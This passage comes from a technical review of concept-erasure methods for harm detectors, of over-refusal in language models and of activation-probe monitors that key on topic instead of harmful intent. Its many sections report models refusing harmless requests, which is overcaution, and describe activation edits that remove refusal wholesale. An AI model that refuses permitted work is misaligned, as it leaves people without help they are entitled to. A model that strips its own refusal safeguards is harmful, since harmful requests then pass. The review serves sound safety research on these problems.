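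Theorem 2 in the same paper generalizes this. If two projections remove the same subspace, an invertible linear map turns the output of one into the output of the other. A linear classifier can undo that map by adjusting its weights. So if developers refit the classifier without a penalty on large weights, and the training loss has a single minimum, both projections give identical predictions. The amount of harm signal lost depends only on what the eraser removes, and SPLICE and LEACE remove the same direction. He and colleagues compared the two on their chest X-rays, and the results of retrained linear classifiers differed by at most 0.009.

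SPLICE can help when the classifier can't adjust freely. Suppose a frozen detector reads the first coordinate and flags scores above 0.3. At *r* = 0.8, harmful items with the confound score 0.2 after LEACE, so the detector misses them, but it catches them after SPLICE. A penalty on large weights also restricts the classifier, because it makes it harder to amplify a signal that LEACE has shrunk.

Language models are the main practical case, because retraining their last layer takes a lot of computation. Holstege and colleagues gave Llama models sentence openings such as "the plumber wanted that" and measured the odds that the next word was "he" rather than "she". Each profession had a stereotype score for how strongly stereotypes link it to men, and a factual score for how strongly facts do ("waitress" has a low factual score). They erased the stereotype score and tried to preserve the factual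 one. The table shows the factor by which a one-unit rise in each score multiplied the odds of "he". A factor of 1 means no effect.

| | Llama 2 7B, stereotype | Llama 2 7B, fact | Llama 3.1 8B, stereotype | Llama 3.1 8B, fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 0.82 | 13.43 |

Both methods removed most of the influence of stereotypes, and SPLICE kept more of the influence of facts. In Llama 2 7B, SPLICE increased the influence of facts by more than half instead of just preserving it. The two-coordinate case suggests that this happens because SPLICE has to scale up what remains to restore the covariance without using the confound. In that case, harmful items without the confound score 5 instead of 1. A frozen harm detector could become overconfident in the same way.

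When Holstege and colleagues used all 28 professions in the biographies, where gender and profession are less closely related, SPLICE had almost no advantage. With a frozen classifier, accuracy was 81.1% after either method. They also found that SPLICE did worse on one language task as they applied it to more layers. They have no theory of when preserving the covariance is the best choice.

### Erasing within each harm label

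He and colleagues trace the problem to the goal that LEACE and SPLICE share, which is to give items with and without the confound the same average representation over the whole population. A harm detector arguably needs the confound to make no difference among harmless items or among harmful ones instead. He and colleagues prove that if harm and the confound are correlated, a representation can't meet both goals and still contain a linear harm signal.

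Suppose that, in the example of 10,000 comments, a linear score averages *a* for abusive comments and *b* for harmless ones, whether or not they mention the group. Comments that mention the group then average 0.4*a* + 0.6*b*, and the others average 0.05*a* + 0.95*b*. The difference is 0.35(*a* − *b*), which is zero only if abusive and harmless comments have the same average score. An eraser that equalises the overall averages must therefore lower the scores of comments that mention the group relative to other comments with the same label, or separate abusive from harmless comments less well in one set than in the other. LEACE lowers the scores in the two-coordinate case, where harmless items with the confound score 1.6 below harmless items without it at *r* = 0.8.

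Task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE) is designed for the second goal only. It calculates the covariance between the representation and the confound separately for harmful and harmless items, then removes both resulting directions. The formula is otherwise the same as LEACE's. Developers need labels for both harm and the confound to fit the eraser, but not to apply it, because the transformation is the same for every item.

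In the two-coordinate case, *W* is constant within each label, so only the second coordinate varies with the confound within a label. TC-LEACE turns (*W*, *Z*) into (*W*, *rW*), which leaves the harm coordinate unchanged and replaces the other with the best linear prediction of *Z* from *W*. At *r* = 0.8 and with the same noise as before, the detector misses 2.3% of harmful items that have the confound, compared with 34.5% after LEACE.

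Fitting LEACE to balanced data would achieve the same miss rate. But balancing the 10,000 comments meant discarding 8,000 of them, while TC-LEACE can use them all.

### The tests on X-rays and faces

He and colleagues designed TC-LEACE for hospitals that share representations of X-rays. A recipient should be able to diagnose a collapsed lung without learning more about the patient's treatment than the diagnosis reveals. The table shows AUROCs for detecting collapsed lungs and, in the last three rows, for detecting the chest tube that served as the confound.

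| | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear detector | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Those with a tube | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
| Those without a tube | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Collapsed lung, nonlinear detector | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, linear classifier | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, best classifier | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
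| Tube, all images, best classifier | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |

TC-LEACE reduced the linear detector's loss by about three quarters, from 0.176 to 0.042. Most of the gain came from patients with a tube, the cases that LEACE had made hardest to detect. Detection also improved for patients without a tube, so TC-LEACE did more than keep the shortcut. Among images with the same diagnosis, the tube was about as hard to recover as after LEACE. But neither method hid the tube from nonlinear classifiers.

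On photographs of faces, the benefit of TC-LEACE depended on how strongly the paired attributes were correlated. In the most strongly correlated third of pairs, it avoided about two thirds of the loss that LEACE caused in comparisons between people with and without the confound. In the least correlated third, it did very slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it removes up to two directions and LEACE removes only one. Across all pairs, its advantage was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

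### The price

After TC-LEACE, anyone who can predict harm can still use that prediction to predict the confound. Where the confound raises the harm rate by β, the harm label alone predicts the confound with an AUROC of 0.5 + β/2, which is 0.675 for the 10,000 comments and 0.886 for the X-rays. TC-LEACE is designed to preserve this link, so it looks worse than LEACE if developers test only whether a classifier can recover the confound over all items, as in the last row of the table.

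This drawback seems acceptable for a harm detector. Even a perfect detector would more often flag comments that mention the group, so its flags would reveal something about who the comments concern. But TC-LEACE doesn't suit a website that wants equal flag rates for all groups. It doesn't guarantee equal error rates either, because groups with equal average scores can have different numbers of items above the threshold.

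TC-LEACE also depends heavily on correct harm labels. Suppose again that annotators wrongly labelled 100 of the 400 apparently abusive comments that mention the group, and that the representation is (*W*, *Z*), with *W* recording real harm. Among comments labelled harmless, only the second coordinate varies with the confound. Among those labelled abusive, the first coordinate varies with it too, because comments that mention the group are less often really abusive. TC-LEACE then removes two different directions, which together span the whole representation, so no harm signal is left. Averaging the two covariances, weighted by how common each label is, and removing only the resulting direction would preserve far more of the harm signal, leaving roughly *W* + 0.07*Z*. In the X-ray test, experts had marked the collapsed lungs and tubes, so the results are little guide to how well the method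 works with bad labels.

Rare combinations cause a further problem. Only 170 of the X-rays showed a tube without a collapsed lung, and about 100 of them were used to fit TC-LEACE. On new patients without a collapsed lung, a linear classifier could still detect the tube with an AUROC of 0.651 after TC-LEACE, compared with 0.608 after LEACE. When He and colleagues fitted TC-LEACE to the same images they tested it on, the AUROC fell to 0.502, close to chance, so the remaining signal came from estimation error.

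### Finding both directions at once

Before SPLICE, Holstege and colleagues proposed joint subspace estimation in the paper with the example of cows on grass. The method trains linear classifiers for the task and the confound together and requires their weight vectors to be perpendicular. It then projects out the task direction and repeats the training, so that eventually no evidence of the task remains for the confound classifier to use. It removes a confound direction only if that direction predicts the confound better than chance and better than it predicts the task.

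In the two-coordinate case, the method would assign the first coordinate to harm and the second to the confound, leaving (*W*, 0). A linear classifier could still predict the confound from *W*, but the method would remove nothing more, because *W* predicts harm even better. The method therefore lacks LEACE's guarantee and has much the same drawback as TC-LEACE.

Joint subspace estimation preserved accuracy better than LEACE and INLP on photographs of birds and faces, especially when the correlation was strong. It did about as well as LEACE on pairs of sentences. The task there was to spot contradictions, and the confound was a pair of exclamation marks. Holstege and colleagues suspect that training BERT on the correlated data had mixed the two features. When they trained BERT only on sentences without the exclamation marks, joint subspace estimation was the only method that didn't reduce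 accuracy.

Requiring the directions to be perpendicular may not suit harm detection. A slur that is also a term of affection in AAE is evidence of both harm and dialect, so the two directions may overlap. The method would then have to assign the shared part to either harm or dialect.

### Removing nonlinear traces

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, try to hide the confound from nonlinear classifiers as well. They train an encoder *e* that compresses a representation **x**, and a decoder *d* that reconstructs **x** from the result and the value *c* of the confound. Training minimises

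‖**x** − *d*(*e*(**x**), *c*)‖² + λ HSIC(*e*(**x**), *c*)

averaged over the items in the first term. HSIC (the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion) measures statistical dependence, including nonlinear dependence, and λ sets its weight. Since the decoder receives the confound separately, the encoder can drop it without making reconstruction harder. The method needs no task labels.

After erasure, a classifier could recover gender from BERT's representations of the biographies with about 56% accuracy, which is roughly chance, and profession with about 74%. The previous best method kept only 61% accuracy on profession at the same level of gender leakage, even with the profession labels. On representations from a LLaMA model, Simai and colleagues kept about 81% accuracy on profession, but gender was recoverable with 63% accuracy. They also erased dialect, as a proxy for race, from BERT's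 representations of tweets, where the tasks were to predict a tweet's sentiment and whether it mentions another user. On both tasks, their method kept more accuracy than the older method run without task labels, at a similar level of leakage.

These results may not carry over to a confound that strongly predicts harm. The theory behind the method assumes that the confound is independent of everything else in the representation, and Simai and colleagues acknowledge that perfect erasure and perfect preservation are otherwise incompatible. The conflict is worse than with LEACE, which left information that the nonlinear X-ray detector could still use. A perfect nonlinear eraser would remove that information too, so Zhao and Gordon's theorem would apply to every detector, linear or nonlinear. In the two-coordinate case at *r* = 0.8, the error rates for items with and without the confound would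 add up to at least 80 percentage points.

### Erasing without knowing the confound

All these methods require labels showing which items carry the confound. In *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026) tested whether developers can do without these labels. Their simplest method deletes the direction in which the representations vary most. Another sorts the representations into clusters and gives LEACE the clusters in place of the labels.

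The task was to find documents about the same thing in collections where language or source was the confound. In the table, leakage is the AUROC of a linear classifier that predicts the confound, and retrieval is the share of searches with a matching document in the first ten results.

| | Leakage, true labels | Leakage, clusters | Retrieval, true labels | Retrieval, clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
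| Swiss documents, three languages | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.969 | 0.969 |
| US Supreme Court cases, three sources | 0.615 | 0.699 | 0.800 | 0.787 |

The clusters apparently matched the languages of the Swiss documents, and nothing was lost, but they matched the sources of the court cases less well. Kiepura and colleagues also found that nonlinear classifiers could often still recover the confound when linear ones could not.

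Harm itself may be the most prominent pattern in the data, so an eraser without information about which feature is the confound may remove the evidence of harm. In the two-coordinate case at *r* = 0.8, the representations vary most in the direction in which harm and the confound rise together. Deleting that direction destroys the harm signal in the 90% of items where the two agree.

### What has been tested on harm labels

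Of the methods above, SPLICE has the most direct test on harm labels. Holstege and colleagues used texts in English, German and French that people had labelled toxic or harmless, with language as the confound. In the most skewed version, 1,500 of the 1,666 English training texts were toxic, compared with 83 of the 833 texts in each of the other languages. They erased language from the representations, refitted a linear classifier with a penalty on large weights, and tested it on texts where English no longer predicted toxicity. The stronger the correlation in the training data, the more SPLICE outperformed LEACE, both in overall accuracy and in accuracy on the worst combination of label and language. In the biographies experiment, however, this advantage disappeared as they reduced the penalty, as Theorem 2 predicts. The advantage on toxicity may therefore also depend on how developers refit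 the classifier.

Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, run another test on Jigsaw's collection of comments labelled for toxicity. Before applying an ordinary eraser, they estimate how much removing the confound would weaken prediction of the task, and train a transformation of the representation to reduce that damage. The table gives accuracy on the worst combination of label and confound. For the tweets, the task was again to predict mentions of other users. Every eraser kept linear leakage below 10% on an adjusted scale, compared with 42% for the comments and 55% for the tweets before erasure.

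| | Jigsaw comments | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 53.3% | 39.2% |
| LEACE | 52.6% | 50.5% |
| SPLICE | 52.6% | 50.5% |
| Best nonlinear eraser | 53.1% | 52.3% |
| Preparation, then LEACE | 60.6% | 58.0% |

LEACE and SPLICE gave identical results. On the Jigsaw comments, no standard eraser improved the result for the worst combination by more than 2.4 points, while the preparatory step improved it by 7. That combination could contain either harmful or harmless comments, so the 7-point gain may mean fewer misses or fewer false alarms.

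These studies did not test TC-LEACE, joint subspace estimation or the label-free methods on harm labels. Simai and colleagues did use toxicity labels, but to steer a language model away from writing toxic text. They changed the toxicity feature, which a harm detector has to preserve.

An experiment to settle the question would use one set of comments and one encoder. Annotators who know the dialect or group would label the comments, and the test set would have equal numbers of the four combinations of harm and confound. The researchers would fit each eraser to datasets in which the correlation between harm and the confound ranges from 0 to 0.9, then run a frozen detector, a refitted linear detector and a nonlinear detector on the erased representations. They would set each detector's threshold to flag the same share of harmless comments, and report the miss rate for harmful comments with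 the confound and the false positive rate for harmless comments with it.

LEACE fitted to balanced data should be one of the comparisons, since TC-LEACE is worth using only if it does at least as well. The researchers should also repeat the fitting with the uncorrected labels, because developers seldom have better ones. If TC-LEACE lowered false alarms on harmless comments with the confound without missing more harmful ones, an eraser could spare the evidence of harm. If it did so only with the corrected labels, developers would have to correct their labels before erasing the confound.

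## Whether refusing fewer harmless requests means refusing fewer harmful ones

Over-refusal has much the same cause as the false alarms of toxicity classifiers. The word "kill" is common in requests for help with violence, so a language model can learn to refuse harmless requests that contain it, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a program. Developers could make the model less likely to refuse in general, but then it might also help with violence more often. To reduce both errors, they have to make it better at distinguishing harmless requests from harmful ones.

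Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, show how training links refusals to single words. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 ordinary exchanges and 256 harmful requests with safe responses. In one version of the training data, the safe responses only explained why the request was dangerous or illegal. Each of five other versions also added a stock refusal to the start of the response when the request contained a particular word: "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot". Each word appeared in about 51 of the harmful requests.

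Kim and Kim then asked each model 50 harmless questions per word. The model with refusals attached to "shoot" answered 72% of the questions containing that word, compared with 88% for the model without stock refusals. For the other four words, the drop was between 6 and 24 percentage points. The largest drop, for "money", mostly didn't depend on which word the refusals were attached to, since all five models with stock refusals answered far fewer of those questions. For the other words, the models answered about as many questions as before unless the refusals were attached to that word. About 50 examples were apparently enough to create the shortcut.

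### Measuring both errors

Researchers measure over-refusal with harmless requests that look harmful. XSTest, a widely used collection from 2024, has 250 such requests and 200 harmful ones for contrast. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) points out that alarming words occur in both sets, so a model can't do well by reacting to the words alone. OR-Bench's harder set has 1,319 requests that sound harmful but were classified as safe in its moderation step. *FalseReject* (2025) adds 16,000 queries in 44 categories and reports frequent over-refusal among the 29 models it covers.

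A low over-refusal rate means little unless we also know how often the model fails to refuse harmful requests. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes a model that had learned to give a fixed refusal to unsafe requests. On XSTest, it refused only 9.2% of the harmless requests but failed to refuse 24% of the harmful ones.

The results also depend on what counts as a refusal. Many studies identify refusals by stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) warns that this can overstate an improvement, because a model may drop the phrase and still decline to help. A model can also answer poorly without refusing. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B refused 19.5% of 200 harmless requests, but GPT-5.1 rated only 68.5% of its responses as both helpful and correct. The remaining 12% were neither refusals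 nor good answers.

Over-refusal is much rarer in everyday use than on these benchmarks, which consist of requests chosen to provoke it. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), three recent open models refused between 2.3% and 4.3% of 100,000 real prompts, some of which may have been harmful. However, Beam was less likely to answer harmless requests on topics related to safety. Its errors therefore mostly affect people who ask about those topics, much as a toxicity classifier's errors affect people who mention certain groups.

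### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

A model may refuse to help kill a process even though its representation distinguishes that from killing a person. In that case, fewer false refusals need not mean more help with violence, as they would if the representation didn't distinguish the two.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence of this by comparing representations at two tokens (words or pieces of words) in the prompt. They used the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the formatting markers that follow the request. At each token, they checked whether a request's representation was closer to those of harmful requests that the model refused or to those of harmless requests that it answered.

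At the end of the request, wrongly refused harmless requests were closer to the other harmless ones, and harmful requests that the model answered were closer to the other harmful ones. At the end of the prompt, requests instead clustered by whether the model would refuse them. The model had apparently encoded the wrongly refused requests as harmless, but this information did not determine its response.

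Zhao and colleagues then estimated a harmfulness direction from the first point and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. To test what each direction does, they described a harmless request to the model, such as making a cake, and asked whether the request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Shifting the model's representation along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while shifting it along the refusal direction generally left the answer as "No".

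The second result is less informative than the first, because "No" is a refusal word. The refusal direction could make that answer more likely whatever the model encodes about harm. In a discussion below their post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers accept that the direction may simply elicit refusal wording. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) supports this reading, since it finds that refusals for safety and for lack of knowledge share a dominant direction.

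Later studies found a similar separation in other models. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) locates a multilingual model's harm signal mainly in the middle layers and the change that produces a refusal in the late layers. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.16 in GPT-OSS, a model that reasons before it answers. But refusals seemed to depend specifically on harm in only two of the four models it compares. In a third, they seemed to depend on moral content more broadly, and the fourth was unclear. A remedy that works for one model may therefore fail for another.

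Over-refusal also seems to vary more across tasks than refusal of harmful requests. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, gave Llama-3.1-8B harmless tasks with alarming content, such as analysing the sentiment of "How to kill a person?". A single direction accounted for about 80% of the pattern in refusals of harmful requests across tasks. Over-refused requests stayed close to answered requests for the same task, and their small shift towards refusal had a different direction in each task. The evidence on over-refusal is thin, because all 48 cases in the main dataset came from translation and sentiment analysis, though Maskey and colleagues report a similar pattern in a larger set of twelve tasks.

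### A new threshold or a better distinction

A remedy may greatly reduce over-refusal but slightly increase compliance with harmful requests. One way to judge it is to estimate what raising the refusal threshold alone would have achieved. Suppose that a model refuses requests whose refusal score exceeds a threshold, and that the scores of harmful and harmless requests are normally distributed with the same spread. If the model answers 1.6% of harmful requests, the threshold is 2.14 standard deviations below their average score. Raising it by 0.54 standard deviations would make the model answer 5.4% of them. If the model originally answered 14.8% of harmless requests, it would now answer 31%. A remedy that lets the model answer more than 31% of harmless requests, with the same 5.4% compliance on harmful ones, has probably made it better at telling the two apart.

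These starting figures come from Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, whose remedy raised the share of harmless requests answered to 65.6%. They estimate one direction associated with false refusals and another with refusals of harmful requests. The two overlap, so removing the first also weakens justified refusals. In an initial test, removing it raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-2-7B answered from 2.3% to 46.1%. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract the shared part from the false-refusal direction before removing it, and the model then answered only 3.1% of harmful requests in the same test. Linear erasure has a similar problem when harm and the confound are correlated.

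The table shows their main results, using harmless requests from OR-Bench. The last column gives the estimated effect of a threshold change that would produce the same result on harmful requests.

| | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered | Harmless, threshold change only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3.2% → 2.3% | 60.9% → 74.2% | 55% |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.6% → 5.4% | 14.8% → 65.6% | 31% |
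| Llama-2-13B | 1.6% → 2.3% | 5.5% → 26.7% | 7% |
| Llama-2-70B | 2.3% → 0.8% | 4.7% → 30.5% | 2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.1% → 6.1% | 27.3% → 47.6% | 39% |

All five models did better than the threshold estimate, and two improved on both error rates. The result for Llama-3-8B is the least convincing. The test had only 128 harmful requests, so the changes in the first column amount to one to five requests. On a second set of 100 harmful requests, compliance rose by 2 points for three models and didn't change for Gemma-7B or Llama-2-70B.

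The improvement on harmless requests may be smaller than it looks. Wang and colleagues estimated the false-refusal direction from OR-Bench requests, and the models improved less on other collections. On OKTest, Llama-2-7B improved from 59% to 65%, while Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-8B each fell by one percentage point. The study also identified refusals of harmless requests by matching stock phrases. However, human judges found that, after the change, Llama-2-7B answered 85.2% of the harmless requests in XSTest and none of the harmful ones.

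A written safety instruction had the opposite effect. It lowered the share of harmful requests that Gemma-7B answered from 3.2% to 0.7%, but it also lowered the share of harmless requests answered from 60.9% to 25.0%. By the same estimate, a stricter threshold would have left 37% of harmless requests answered.

Developers can also weaken refusal as a whole by editing a model's activations, but this is a poor remedy for over-refusal. When Maskey and colleagues tried this, over-refusal fell from 55% to 25%, while refusals of harmful requests fell from 65% to 20%. Raising the threshold for refusal until the model refused the same 20% of harmful requests would have cut over-refusal further, to about 14%. A version of the edit adapted to each task eliminated over-refusal, and the model still refused 30% of harmful requests. A threshold change that kept harmful refusals at 30% would have left over-refusal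 at about 22%. The adapted edit therefore separated harmful from harmless requests better, but it also doubled the share of harmful requests that the model answered, from 35% to 70%. The reported rates are all multiples of 5%, so the test may have used only about 20 requests of each kind.

### Changing the training responses

Kim and Kim kept the harmful training requests the same and changed only the safe responses to them. The usual response is a stock refusal followed by an explanation. They compared it with the explanation alone, and with explanations that name the requested action, such as counterfeiting money, instead of calling it "this kind of behavior". The table gives the share of requests each model answered in two harmful collections and two harmless ones.

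| | AdvBench (harmful) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) | XSTest (harmless) | OKTest (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusal and explanation | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, explanation only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, explanation names the action | 4% | 5% | 80% | 72% |
| Mistral-7B, refusal and explanation | 1% | 0% | 49% | 55% |
| Mistral-7B, explanation only | 4% | 6% | 75% | 77% |
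| Mistral-7B, explanation names the action | 6% | 8% | 83% | 85% |

For Llama, removing the stock refusal did better than a threshold change would have. Even based on MaliciousInstruct, where compliance rose, the threshold estimate for XSTest is 59%, below the actual 71%. For Mistral, the estimate based on AdvBench is 71% and the actual figure is 75%, so most of the gain could come from the model refusing less readily. But on four harder collections of harmful requests, the average share answered was 1 point lower for both models without the stock refusal. The method therefore seems to help the models distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, though it carries some risk.

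Uniform wording mattered as much as the refusal itself. When Kim and Kim began the explanations with "Thank you for asking!", Llama answered only 44% of the harmless XSTest requests, nearly as few as with the stock refusal. With 15 differently worded refusals, it answered 55%. A fixed opening is easy to predict from a single word in the request, so training does less to make the model use the rest of the sentence. Among 79 harmless XSTest requests inspected, an alarming word influenced the model's response most in 61% of cases after training with stock refusals, and in none after training with explanations alone.

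These models had only 256 safety examples, far fewer than commercial developers use. A developer with more resources can also add harmless requests with alarming content to the training data, much as Dixon and colleagues added harmless mentions of identity terms. Fine-tuning on the FalseReject data substantially reduced needless refusals in models that don't reason before answering, and improved safety in those that do. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that rewards a model for useful answers to harmless prompts.

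### Steering towards selective refusal

Developers can also steer a model towards refusal, but adding an ordinary refusal vector makes it refuse more of everything. Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*, adjust the vector so that it mainly affects harmful requests. They look for a vector **v** that minimises

‖**z**(**v**, *x*) − **z**(**r**, *x*)‖² + λ‖**z**(**v**, *x*′) − **z**(**0**, *x*′)‖²

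averaged over harmful requests *x* and harmless requests *x*′. Here **r** is the ordinary refusal vector, and **z** is the representation at a later layer after the model adds the given vector. The first term makes the model treat harmful requests as it would with the refusal vector, and the second makes it treat harmless ones as it would without steering. λ sets the balance between them.

| | Harmful requests answered | Harmless, answered fully | Harmless, answered at least partly |
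|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.5% | 56.3% | 95.3% |
| With the refusal vector | 14.1% | 38.4% | 88.4% |
| With OPIUM | 27.5% | 61.3% | 94.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.3% | 43.7% | 56.6% |
| With the refusal vector | 15.3% | 39.0% | 51.9% |
| With OPIUM | 20.3% | 41.0% | 54.1% |

On Qwen, OPIUM answered fewer harmful requests than the unsteered model and gave more full answers to harmless ones. Each improvement is about 16 requests out of roughly 320, and the share of harmless requests answered at least partly fell by one percentage point, so the gain is small. OPIUM also lost most of the protection that the refusal vector provided.

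On Llama, OPIUM refused fewer harmless requests only by also refusing fewer harmful ones. It did no better than applying the ordinary refusal vector to a random half of all requests. With that approach, the model would on average answer 20.3% of the harmful requests and give full answers to 41.3% of the harmless ones.

Another approach is to steer the model only when an internal signal suggests that a request is harmful. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that one existing trigger fired on many harmless mathematics questions, and that another, based on Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness signal, missed many harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues had observed that the harmfulness direction varies between types of harm, which could explain the misses, since examples from one collection may not represent the others. Kwon and colleagues' own trigger uses the refusal direction and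 separated harmful from harmless requests better on the same collections. But mathematics questions contain few alarming words, and a trigger based on the refusal direction would presumably also fire on many of the harmless requests that the model already refuses.

### Current models

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and refuses fewer harmless ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 responds safely to most harmful requests and has one of the lowest rates of refusing harmless requests of any recent model. But in tests of coding requests related to cyberattacks, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but refused more harmless ones too. These reports compare whole models, so they don't show which change in training caused these differences.

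Separate classifiers can block harmless requests that the model itself would answer. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its safeguards passed some requests to a less capable model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes an outside test on graduate-level science questions in which Fable 5 scored 93% if the other model's answers counted and 56% if every blocked question counted as a failure. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* announced a change that reduced these handoffs on biology questions by about 85%. That figure doesn't show whether the safeguards also began to miss more harmful requests.

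For the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic reduced false positives from their level at Fable 5's launch. It still chose a wide safety margin because the model was more capable of cyberattacks, and it expects the classifiers to keep blocking some harmless requests. As a model becomes more capable, each missed attack could do more damage, so a developer may set a stricter threshold even when the classifier has become more accurate.

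## Whether activation monitors can discard topic and keep harm

Probes, which score a request from the monitored model's activations (its internal vectors), can flag harmless requests, just as a model that refuses too often rejects them. If a probe's score rises whenever the topic is malware, it flags security analysts along with criminals. To tell them apart, the score has to depend on what the person wants to do rather than on the topic.

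### How a probe learns the topic

To train a probe, developers run labelled requests through the model and record the activations at one layer, which gives a vector for every token. They combine each request's vectors into one, for example by averaging them or by taking the largest value in each dimension. For the simplest probe, they then calculate the average vector **μ**₁ of the harmful requests and the average vector **μ**₀ of the harmless ones. The score of a new request with vector **z** is **v**·**z**, where

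**v** = (**μ**₁ − **μ**₀) / ‖**μ**₁ − **μ**₀‖

The direction **v** reflects everything that differs on average between the two sets of examples. Researchers often take the harmful examples from AdvBench, a collection of blunt requests for help with crimes and other harm, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The two collections differ in much more than harm. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found that every AdvBench request ended with a full stop and almost no Alpaca request did, so the final punctuation alone separated them with an AUROC above 0.99. Developers can't delete a request's topic as they can a full stop.

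Suppose that a representation has two coordinates, one for a sensitive topic and one for a harmful purpose. If harmful requests average (3, 1) and everyday requests average (0, 0), a probe that scores requests along the line between these averages gives the topic three times the weight of the purpose. Harmful requests then score 3.16 on average, harmless requests on the same topic score 2.85, and everyday requests score 0. If scores vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.5, the probe separates harmful from everyday requests almost perfectly. But a threshold that catches 95% of the harmful requests also flags 84% of the harmless ones on the same topic. A probe that used only the purpose would flag 36% of them at the same detection rate, so discarding the topic would help a great deal.

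### 450 matched pairs

In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz tested probes of this kind on five open models from 2024 and early 2025. Schwarz trained each probe on 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca requests, used another 100 of each to choose the layer and set a threshold aimed at catching 95% of harmful requests, and then kept the probes and thresholds fixed.

A broad test compared additional AdvBench requests with harmless requests from XSTest. A second test used matched pairs, with both items in a pair on the same topic. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled them. There were 450 pairs in four collections, and the table shows results for the main collection of 70 pairs.

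| | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, matched pairs | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 70 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 69 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 66 of 70 | 57 of 70 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 70 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 66 of 70 | 48 of 70 |

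The probes' scores partly reflected harm, since the harmful request scored higher than its partner in 58 to 65 of the 70 pairs. But scores varied so much between pairs that a harmless request on one topic often outscored a harmful request on another. Even when Schwarz chose new thresholds using other matched pairs, the average of the miss rate and the false positive rate was 23% to 33%. On the other three collections, the probes at their original thresholds caught 84% to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 47% to 100% of the harmless ones.

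This problem did not show up on XSTest, where the probes blocked at most 3 of the 250 harmless requests at the same thresholds. Many of these requests have alarming words but innocent topics, so a probe that responds to topic can correctly allow them and still block most security analysts.

The broad test is also easy to pass without activations. Schwarz trained two classifiers on words or short sequences of letters alone. They reached AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.99 on the broad test but only 0.54 and 0.57 on the matched pairs, little better than chance.

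The paper's title refers to this combination of excellent results on broad data and poor decisions on matched requests. Schwarz set criteria for this pattern in advance, and the probes on Llama and the two Mistral models met all of them. The evidence for the Qwen models was mixed, partly because Schwarz could not rule out that new thresholds would bring the average error below 20%.

### What better training recovered

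Schwarz also trained logistic regression, support vector machine and small neural network probes on the same activations and the same broad data. These probes made the opposite error: across the five models, they blocked only 0% to 21% of the matched harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. They had caught at least 92% of the harmful AdvBench requests, so they had presumably learned what AdvBench requests look like.

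Training on matched pairs worked much better. In the three models Schwarz tested this way, probes reached an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995 on pairs they had not seen, and their average error fell to between 4% and 11%. When Schwarz applied them to two of the other collections, AUROC was still 0.930 to 0.982. The activations therefore contain information that distinguishes harm from topic, and a probe can learn to use it if topic does not predict the label in the training data.

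However, classifiers that used only the text also did well after training on matched pairs, with an AUROC of about 0.95 on the main collection. Adding activations to a text-only classifier did not measurably improve it. The language models that drafted the pairs may have worded harmful and harmless requests differently. If so, the probes might not do as well on requests written by people.

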